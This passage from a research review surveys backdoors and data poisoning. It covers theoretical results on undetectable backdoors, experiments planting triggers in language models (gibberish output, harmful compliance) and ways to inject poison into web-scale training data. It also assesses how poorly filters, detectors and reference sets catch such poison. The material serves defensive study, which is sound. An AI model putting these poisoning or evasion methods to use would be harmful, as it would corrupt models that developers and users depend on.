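| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | Random Fourier features | White-box | Certain lattice problems are hard | No |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any procedure, then obfuscation | White-box | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | Yes |

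One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. The random Fourier features method trains a network with one hidden layer by keeping the first set of weights random and fitting only the output weights to the data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also have a white-box result for another kind of network with one hidden layer. Kalavasis and colleagues prove a theorem that covers far more networks, but it compares backdoored models with honest models that have also been obfuscated. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

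All of these backdoors are hidden only from efficient tests. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a white-box result that holds against every test. Their theorem applies to networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input values into m numbers.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences by more than a limited factor, β.
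- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range.

The backdoor is a secret list of numbers z. For any input x, the model gives almost the same output for x + z as for x. Bogdanov and colleagues measure the backdoor's strength by dividing the smallest difference in outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve with any two different inputs by the largest difference in outputs between x and x + z. A strength above 1 means that someone who knows z can find different inputs whose outputs are closer than any efficient outsider can achieve.

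The theorem states that any efficient training program for such networks has a backdoored version with two properties. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the total variation distance between the honest and backdoored models is at most √(m/n), and the strength of the backdoor is at least

2^(n/m)/(β√(nm)).

Only the second property needs cryptographic assumptions. If n is 100 times m, the formula gives a distance of 0.1, so every test would have an average error of at least 45%.

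This is consistent with the earlier argument that an effective attack is detectable, because the test in that argument requires knowing the trigger. Anyone who learns z can check for this backdoor by comparing the model's outputs for two inputs. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that honest trainers could use such a key to prove that a model is theirs. The dishonest trainer knows how to produce pairs of inputs with almost identical outputs, but honestly trained networks of this kind also have such pairs, so a tester without z has little to detect.

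Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that the white-box backdoor for random Fourier features has a strength below 1, so someone without the key can efficiently find better ways to mislead the model than the key provides.

### The attacker in these theorems is the trainer

None of these results is about poisoned datasets. In the white-box result for random Fourier features, the trainer runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. In the result of Bogdanov and colleagues, only the random numbers for the first layer change. In the other two theorems in the table, the attacker alters the finished model. In every case the training data can be clean, and a test of the data would then find nothing. Someone who can only upload pictures to a public collection controls neither the random numbers nor the weights.

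Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suspect that backdoors planted by poisoning would be detectable, citing the success of spectral signatures. That evidence is weak because some poisoned items have features that do not separate from those of clean items. But there is also no proof that poisoning can evade every efficient test. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), no earlier poisoning attack comes with such a formal guarantee.

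### Installing a rule through labels means learning it

Kaneko's earlier result, that a defender can recover trigger rules installed through labels, follows from a short lemma. Let V be the attacker's trigger rule, with V(x) = 1 if the input x should set off the backdoor and V(x) = 0 otherwise. The attacker uses V to label a sample S of inputs drawn independently from a distribution D, and a training program turns S into a model. V can influence training only through these labels, so the program's design and random numbers do not depend on V.

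The attack succeeds if the backdoor rarely fails on triggers and rarely activates on other inputs. Let ε₁ be its failure rate on triggers from D, and ε₀ its activation rate on other inputs from D. Both must be low, because a model that always gives the attacker's output would have ε₁ = 0 but would not follow the rule.

The lemma uses the trained model as a predictor of V. Let h(x) be 1 if the model gives the attacker's output on x, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

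Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ ε₁·Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀·Pr[V(x) = 0] ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁).

If the backdoor fails on 5% of triggers, fires on 2% of other inputs, and half of all inputs are triggers, h is wrong 3.5% of the time. Training and checking the output are both efficient, and h depends on V only through the labelled sample. An efficient program that turns labelled examples into an accurate predictor is by definition a learning algorithm, so the attacker's training program is a learning algorithm for V.

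Because a defender can run the same program on labelled examples, the corollary has two branches:

- If an efficient algorithm can learn V, the defender can recover it with no more labelled examples than the attacker used.
- If no efficient algorithm can learn V, no efficient poisoning procedure can install it with low error rates.

A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is part of the input, a defender with full access can read it. If it is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the lemma applies. The same reasoning applies to poisoning the human preference data used to train language models, provided the attacker can efficiently compute the poisoned data from labelled examples of the rule.

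### Experiments on language models

Kaneko tested both branches on four language models. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The trigger rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and took the remainder after dividing by 1,024. An input was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512, which happens for half of all lists.

In the easy version, one secret position had weight 1 and the others had weight 0, so the rule depended only on whether the number in that position was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. The attacker trained a model to give a fixed response to triggers. The defender trained another copy of the same original model, using the same number of labelled examples, to answer "yes" if an input was a trigger and "no" otherwise.

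The table shows results averaged over three runs, with 10,000 triggers in the training data. Accuracy is the average of two percentages, the percentage of triggers and the percentage of other inputs that a model handles correctly, so guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker, training inputs | Hard rule: attacker, new inputs | Hard rule: defender |
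|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 85% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 82% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 82% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 87% | 51% | 50% |

For the easy rule, the attacker and the defender both became more accurate as the data grew. With Qwen, the attacker's accuracy was 51% with 10 triggers, 58% with 100 and 79% with 1,000, while the defender's was 48%, 57% and 76%. For the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised much of the training data but did not generalise to new inputs.

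The hard rule resembles a standard cryptographic problem, but 16 numbers are too few for the usual security claims to apply. Kaneko relies instead on the known difficulty of learning such rules by gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training fails on this rule, but not that the rule is unlearnable in the sense the corollary requires.

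A second experiment used rules that require between 1 and 10 chosen strings to appear together in a text. Kaneko tried six sample sizes, from 30 to 10,000, and recorded the smallest that brought the error down to 5%. For every rule, the attacker's median size was either equal to the defender's or one step smaller. Each step is a factor of about three, so the match is rough.

The defender in that comparison received correct labels. Kaneko also tried a more realistic source of labels, using an existing program called Piccolo to search the backdoored model for likely triggers. The defender then labelled inputs by whether the model gave the attacker's response. This worked as well as correct labels for one or two strings, and needed about one step more data for three to eight. With nine strings, some runs failed to reach 5% error even with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed. The search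 also had to be given the attacker's response, which a real defender might not know.

In a third experiment, Kaneko adapted three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's and defender's average accuracies were 86% and 84% for sentence structure, 79% and 80% for writing style, and 90% and 88% for the word pattern.

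### What the lemma leaves open

The lemma concerns recovering a rule from inputs already labelled as triggers or non-triggers, so it gives the defender no test to run on a suspect dataset. A defender who holds the poisoned dataset has the attacker's examples but usually not those labels. In the aircraft collection, for example, "airliner" appears on both poisoned jets and thousands of genuine airliners. Kaneko suggests that trigger examples could come from attempts to provoke bad behaviour or from investigations after an incident, but accepts that an attacker can make them hard to obtain.

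The lemma also doesn't cover training inputs that the attacker has optimised against the secret, as in clean-label attacks such as feature collision and Witches' Brew, because these inputs no longer come from the distribution on which the backdoor has to work. Whether such attacks could install a rule that defenders can't efficiently recover remains open. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has done so.

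### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The starting point is an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo some large number, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two answers. The u cancels out, leaving x + y. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result therefore makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never finds out which inputs were faulty.

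To apply this to backdoors, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define a safe result using a distribution of acceptable models, which the defender specifies without looking at the suspect model. Removal is secure if the cleaned model is accurate and its distribution is almost the same as the specified one, whichever accurate model the attacker supplied. The defender can check the suspect model's accuracy on a few random labelled examples. The security assumption is only about the true labels, and the attacker must not control them.

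One theorem covers inputs drawn uniformly from all sequences of n values, each +1 or −1. It assumes that the true labels are close to a weighted sum of terms, where each term is a product of some of the input values and each weight is at least τ in absolute value. Shallow decision trees are an example. Any sufficiently accurate model must contain the same large terms, even if it has a backdoor. The defender extracts the list of terms from the suspect model and estimates their weights from clean data. The resulting model is within negligible total variation distance of an acceptable one.

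Another theorem applies when the true labels are nearly a linear function of n measurements and the inputs are spread evenly over a bounded convex region. To get an answer for a suspicious input, the defender picks two random points on a line with it, runs the model on them, and extrapolates linearly from the two outputs to the suspicious input. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the results. Each point on its own is a typical input, so the model is probably accurate there. The number of model queries does not depend on n, whereas learning the function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to n.

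The correction can make answers less accurate. With n measurements, if the suspect model is accurate to within δ/(20n) on nearly all inputs, the corrected answers are accurate to within δ. For 100 measurements, the permitted error therefore grows 2,000-fold. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a refined version reduces this growth from order n to order n^0.9, and the attacker can't push the average answer in either direction.

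Adding noise to the suspicious input, as in the defence against WaNet, is less secure because an attacker who knows how much noise the defender uses can corrupt the model's answers throughout the region around that input.

These theorems apply however the backdoor got into the model, so they also cover poisoning, provided the model is accurate on clean inputs. Their assumptions about the true labels are much harder to justify for photographs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could work in practice.

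### When a fast defence exists

Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited time can recognise a randomly chosen trigger when the backdoor affects few enough inputs. An efficient defender can do the same for every class of rules that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, because their defence relies on a learning algorithm and is efficient whenever that algorithm is.

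Some defences are much faster than learning. In a decision tree, the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions about the input lead to an endpoint, called a leaf, which gives the label. When inputs are random strings of bits, the defender can count the questions on the way to the leaf and raise an alarm if there are too many.

Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoor affects at most one input in 2⁶⁰. The original and altered trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves as the trigger, one in each tree. This group can be that small only if the paths to the two leaves contain at least 60 questions in total, so at least one path has 30 or more. A random input takes such a long path in the original tree with probability at most 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million, so the long path is almost certainly in the altered tree.

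For more general programs, an efficient defence can be impossible. Assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, Christiano and colleagues prove that for every efficient defender, there is some circuit of moderate size on which it does not do noticeably better than guessing. This holds even if the backdoor changes the answer on only one input out of 2ⁿ. A defender with unlimited time would almost always succeed in that case.

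Kaneko notes that the attacker in this theorem chooses the altered program directly, which a poisoner cannot do. But Kaneko's defender has many labelled trigger examples, while the defender in this game has one suspicious input. The lemma about labels therefore doesn't prove that a defender can efficiently recognise a poisoned model's trigger when it first appears.

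## How well does detection work on real training sets?

In a large training set, poison can be so rare that even an accurate filter flags mostly clean items. Esfandiari and colleagues reported a filter that missed 2.2% of poisoned images and flagged 0.8% of clean ones for one patch attack. In a set of 50,000 images with 0.1% poison, a filter with those error rates would catch about 49 of the 50 poisoned images but also flag about 400 clean ones, so only about one flagged image in nine would be poisoned.

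The filter may still be useful if the defender only deletes the flagged images, since that removes less than 1% of the collection. Inspecting every flagged image, or accusing whoever supplied them, is harder to justify. The number of flags is also weak evidence of an attack. A clean collection would produce about 400 flags, give or take 20, and the poisoned one produces about 450. But a clean collection would also produce about 450 if the true false positive rate were 0.9% instead of 0.8%.

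The problem is much worse for text collections. If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, a filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% flags about 100,000 clean documents. Even if it catches all 250, only about one flagged document in 400 is poisoned, and checking every flagged document for one minute would take about 42 working weeks. The number of false alarms has a standard deviation of about 316, so 250 extra flags would not stand out. To flag no more clean documents than poisoned ones, the filter would need a false positive rate of at most 2.5 in a million.

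Deletion would still remove only 0.1% of the data, but the deleted documents are not a random sample. The Alan Turing Institute's guidance page *Data Poisoning Detection* warns that false positives can remove legitimate but unusual examples and make the data less diverse. An attacker who knows what share of poisoned documents the filter catches can also compensate by submitting more. If 250 documents have to get through and the filter stops 90%, the attacker submits 2,500.

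### How many poisoned documents does an attack need?

The figure of 250 comes from experiments on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, in which it learns from a huge body of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the data and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

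Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard for a language model to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as success. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

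The amount of clean data grew about twentyfold between the smallest and largest models, while the number of poisoned documents the attacker needed stayed the same. When poison overlaps with clean data, the number needed for detection grows with the square root of the amount of data, so it would have risen about 4.5-fold. This poison hardly overlaps with ordinary prose, so a filter for unpredictable text should find much of it. But Souly and colleagues note that such filters can produce false positives, because real data contain many anomalies.

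They found the same pattern in two other settings. In the first, they resumed pretraining a model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, at poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. The second was fine-tuning, a later stage of training on a smaller set of chosen examples, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

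These are simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex ones need more poison. In a small test, they found that a backdoor planted in pretraining did not survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

Later results are mixed on whether the effects of poisoning survive further training on clean data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that one design of poison survived three stages of clean training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, while another design installed a much weaker backdoor. The poison rate was 0.1%, about 600 times the smallest share in the experiments with 250 documents. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text that favoured one company over a rival, also at a rate of 0.1%. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters,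 the poison raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points after pretraining, but only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning on clean examples. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, fine-tuning reduced the effect from 18.6 points to 7.4.

The constant-number rule also has exceptions in fine-tuning. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) studies poison meant to make a model answer someone called Michael in German. With 100,000 clean examples, one model did this after training with 500 poisoned examples but not with 400. Yet training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone had no effect, so here the clean data helped the attack. Success also depended on the batch size, the number of examples the training program processes before each adjustment to the model. Batches of 16, 32 or 64 gave a success rate of 0%.

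At a batch size of 128, an attack with 1,500 poisoned examples succeeded 42% to 62% of the time, regardless of how many clean examples were added, up to 400,000. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean ones weakened the attack once batches averaged less than one poisoned example. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one simple attack under one training procedure, and a defender can't treat it as a safe limit.

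### Getting poison into web data

All these experiments put the poison directly into the training set, but a real attacker has to get it there. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found two ways to do this. The first targets large image collections that are distributed only as lists of web addresses with captions, so that each user has to download the pictures themselves. When a listed domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy the domain and serve different pictures from it. For 60 dollars a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images.

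To test whether that would be enough, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy, or 0.00025% of the total. The resulting model misclassified a chosen picture as intended in 60% of trials. In a second test, the same number of images made a safety filter reject a harmless picture more than 90% of the time.

The second way is to edit Wikipedia just before it takes one of its regular snapshots, which many language datasets use. The snapshot program copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can time each edit to within an hour, on average, of when the program copies that article. The snapshot keeps the edit even if a moderator soon undoes it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this could poison 6.5% of English articles, though they expect that bans and editing limits would prevent an attacker from reaching that share.

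Wikipedia is only a small part of most language datasets. Graf and colleagues looked at a wider route, the comment sections of ordinary websites, and estimated the chance that a planted comment ends up in training data:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

The first factor is the share of web pages with comments. The second is the share of comments that survive when a program extracts a page's text, and the third is the share of those pages that pass the usual quality and language filters. To get 250 documents into the training set, an attacker would have to try posting comments on about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated posting. They simulated the comments in downloaded pages instead of posting them, so their estimate does not account for spam protection that is invisible in a page's code.

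The filters removed about 94% of the pages with planted comments and about 93% of the pages with the original comments. They make the attack harder, but they don't distinguish poisoned text from honest text.

Carlini and colleagues searched for signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain attack and found none. By 2026, deliberately bad data had reached at least one training set. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) traced the output of tools that opponents of AI have built to interfere with web crawlers. These include Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, and Poison Fountain, which gives them plausible code and prose with deliberate errors.

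In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl, a public web archive and the source of many training sets, stored 564 different documents from three such sites. Zhang and colleagues then searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a published training set, and found one page from Nepenthes. This is roughly the expected number, because the archive held 36 Nepenthes pages from the same period and FineWeb's filters keep about 3% of them. None of this output is known to contain a backdoor, and the researchers did not test its effect on a model.

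### Honest data change too

Web data change constantly without any attacker, so comparing a new download with an older, trusted one does not reliably reveal tampering. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, a 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those were identical to the originals. Website owners had resized, re-encoded or replaced the other 1.8 million.

Carlini and colleagues found that within about nine months of LAION-400M's release, 183 million of its images no longer closely matched the originals. They inspected a few thousand of the affected websites, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. Their test attack on the same collection succeeded with 1,000 images, so innocent changes would outnumber such an attack by 183,000 to one.

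Changes like these break exchangeability, so the limit on false alarms in a conformal test no longer holds. Suppose a defender sets the false positive rate at 0.1% using last year's documents, and ordinary changes in the web raise the true rate to 0.2%. In a clean set of 100 million new documents, the increase produces 100,000 extra flags, 400 times as many as a 250-document attack could add.

Clean data can also look suspicious even when it hasn't changed. *TraceGuard* (2026) tested its filter for image-text pairs on datasets with no planted poison, so every removal was a mistake. The filter still removed examples because of harmless relationships among them, even when several of its measures had to agree.

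### Finding data to trust

A recent reference set would reduce the problem of change, but the defender may have to pick it from the same untrusted source. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, measured what happens when a little poison slips in. They gave a leading detector of poisoned images 100 trusted pictures, and it caught 99.95% of the poison. When they replaced one of the 100 with a poisoned picture, it caught 3.11%. Other kinds of defence also deteriorated:

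| Defence | Measure | Clean reference set | Poison added | Contaminated reference set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item-level filter | Poison caught | 99.95% | 1 of 100 | 3.11% |
| Model-level test | AUROC | 99.9% | 10 of 1,000 | 62.8% |
| Backdoor removal, first method | Trigger still works | 18.8% | 30 of 1,000 | 62.7% |
| Backdoor removal, second method | Trigger still works | 12.6% | 8 of 1,000 | 81.8% |

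The item-level filter collapses much more severely than the theory of conformal tests predicts when one reference item in 100 is bad. A conformal test uses the reference items only to rank a suspect, so one bad item can change the rank by only one place. But a detector trained on the reference set can learn to treat the trigger as normal.

Checking the reference set by hand helps against some attacks. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 people from data-labelling companies to inspect sets of 1,000 pictures, with 100 poisoned pictures in each set. The inspectors missed about 8% of the poisoned pictures when only the label was wrong, and about 11% when both the picture and the label had been altered. When only the picture had been altered, they missed more than 86%. They also rejected about 9% of the clean pictures.

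Suppose 1% of a collection is poisoned and a defender needs 100 trusted pictures. A random selection has about a 37% chance of containing no poison. Based on the figures above, keeping only pictures that pass inspection raises that chance to about 89% for poison with false labels, but only to about 39% for clean-label poison.

Automated selection was no more reliable in one test by Zeng and colleagues. They used a standard outlier method to choose the 100 most typical pictures of the target class, and all 100 were poisoned. Their own method, Meta-Sift, tries to divide the collection so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. They report that it selected only clean pictures under a wide range of attacks. It relies on poison being different enough from clean data that a model trained on one fails on the other, and an attacker who knows the method could try to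 make the poison more similar to clean data.

The lack of a clean reference set is a smaller obstacle when poison is very rare. If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has a 99.75% chance of being clean. However, a conformal test with a false positive rate of 2.5 in a million needs about 400,000 reference documents, and a random sample of that size contains one poisoned document on average.

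### Filters for language-model data

Developers already filter web text for quality before training on it. Zhang and colleagues tested whether such filters also stop poison. Three people checked a sample of Poison Fountain's output and found errors in 66.5% of the code and 69.6% of the prose. The table shows how much of the output passed four published filtering systems, compared with similar genuine material.

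| Material | Filtering system | Poison Fountain output kept | Genuine material kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | StarCoder2 | 93.6% | 95.0% |
| Technical prose | C4 | 50.8% | 55.3% |
| Technical prose | FineWeb | 13.0% | 0.3% |
| Technical prose | DCLM | 0.1% | 0.2% |

DCLM removes nearly all of the false prose, but also nearly all of the genuine technical documentation. FineWeb keeps a larger share of the false prose than of the genuine documentation. The filters measure form, such as punctuation and the mix of symbols and words, and don't check whether statements are true or programs work. When the researchers rebuilt the pages of one crawler trap, 91.9% passed FineWeb's filters, but only 16.4% passed without full stops at the ends of paragraphs.

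Zhang and colleagues also ran filters on poisoned data from three published backdoor attacks and on the clean original of each poisoned item. The attacks target film reviews, programs that complete code, and preference data, which records people's choices between answers and is used to train a model how to behave. In every case, the share of poisoned items that passed was within 6.4 percentage points of the share of clean items that passed. Some filters kept more of the poisoned preference data than of the clean originals.

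In *Winter Soldier* (2025), by contrast, the poison for pretraining data looked so unnatural that an ordinary quality classifier rated every item as low quality. But the attack was not designed to be stealthy, and quality filters also reject a lot of legitimate text. DCLM's classifier, for instance, rejects almost nine in ten genuine English pages from an unfiltered crawl.

Fine-tuning sets are small enough for closer inspection, but filters have not done much better there. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tests a filter that removes texts with high perplexity, on the theory that a trigger makes a text unusual. The filter's threshold allows a false positive rate of at most 5%.

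| Training data | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | Poison caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 24.7 | 20.7 | 2.8% |
| Opinions in short messages (TweetEval) | 233.1 | 59.0 | 0% |
| Harmless requests that models tend to refuse (FalseReject) | 92.4 | 34.8 | 0% |

The filter flagged unpredictable text, but the poisoned texts were more predictable than the clean ones. A second filter removed examples that were hard for a partly trained model to fit. On two of the three tasks, its AUROC was 0.000, which means that nearly every poisoned example ranked as less suspicious than nearly every clean one. Flagging the easiest examples instead would have caught at least 99% of the poison at the same false positive rate. But a defender has to choose whether to flag hard or easy examples without knowing the attack, and repeated or formulaic clean text is also easy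 to fit.

Two other attacks got past several filters each. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary ones. It tested three anomaly detectors and a language model that judged each example's quality, and most versions found none of the poison. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) measures how well an attack works after a defence has processed the training data. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 56% of the time. The best of four filters lowered this to 48%, and rewriting every example in different words lowered it to 36%. On clean data, the rate was 0.25%.

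A language model can find some poisoned examples when they make up a large share of the training data. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), a model rated how concerning each training example was. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven examples with the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of five were, and at 3.125%, one of three was.

These counts are tiny, but precision falls with the poison rate about as fast as expected from the base rates. If the monitor gives its top rating to fixed shares of poisoned and clean examples at every poison rate, a precision of 5/7 at the highest rate implies about 54% and 36% at the two lower rates. At a poison rate of 0.1%, fewer than one in fifty of the top-rated examples would be poisoned.

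A defender can also test the model after fine-tuning. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) audits models for poison that affects one particular task. Given the task to examine, it detected 61 to 64 of 108 poisoned models, depending on the run. It did better on strong attacks, detecting 45 to 49 of the 53 models on which the attack worked at least 60% of the time. When it also had to find the task, it was right for about half of the poisoned models.

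The detector flagged one of 30 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%. If it is the observed 3.3% and one model in 100 is poisoned, about six in seven flagged models would be clean.

Most of these figures come from papers that introduce the attack or the detector they test, usually on data with a far higher proportion of poison than 250 documents in 100 million. Zhang and colleagues are an exception, since others had developed both the filters and the poison they tested.

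### Recording where data came from

Statistical tests examine the content of the data, so they can miss poison that looks ordinary. Records of origin can help in these cases. The simplest record is a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. If the maintainer of an image list publishes a hash for each picture, users can discard every picture that no longer matches. This stops the expired-domain attack even if users don't know what the poison looks like. The maintainers of six datasets published hashes after Carlini and colleagues reported the problem.

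Hash checks also reject files with harmless changes. A user who checked CC3M's hashes in 2023 would have lost 1.8 million of the 2.9 million pictures still online. Hashes that tolerate small changes would save many of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match such a hash. Even an exact match shows only that a file hasn't changed since the maintainer first saw it, so a file that was already poisoned then will still pass.

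For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggest visiting articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker can't time an edit. Moderators take about 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so this would protect about 90% of articles. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in that time.

The source of a document can help indicate how suspicious to be of it, even though the open web has no trusted first version to compare with. Graf and colleagues propose treating comments separately from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and checking for text that has appeared since the last crawl. Zhang and colleagues found their three sites through public posts where people had disclosed them. Matching known poison would not have worked for Poison Fountain, because it generates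 new text for every request.

Knowing the likely route also makes statistical tests more powerful. Suppose all 250 poisoned documents arrived through comment sections, and pages with comments make up 3.4% of the 100 million documents, as they do of the web pages that Graf and colleagues sampled. If the defender applies the filter only to those pages, a 0.1% false positive rate produces about 3,400 false alarms instead of 100,000. If the filter catches all the poison, one flagged document in 15 is poisoned, up from one in 400. The standard deviation of the number of false alarms falls from 316 to 58, so 250 extra flags would be strong evidence that something is wrong, provided the defender knows the false positive rate for such pages accurately. The defender would still miss any poison that arrived by another route.
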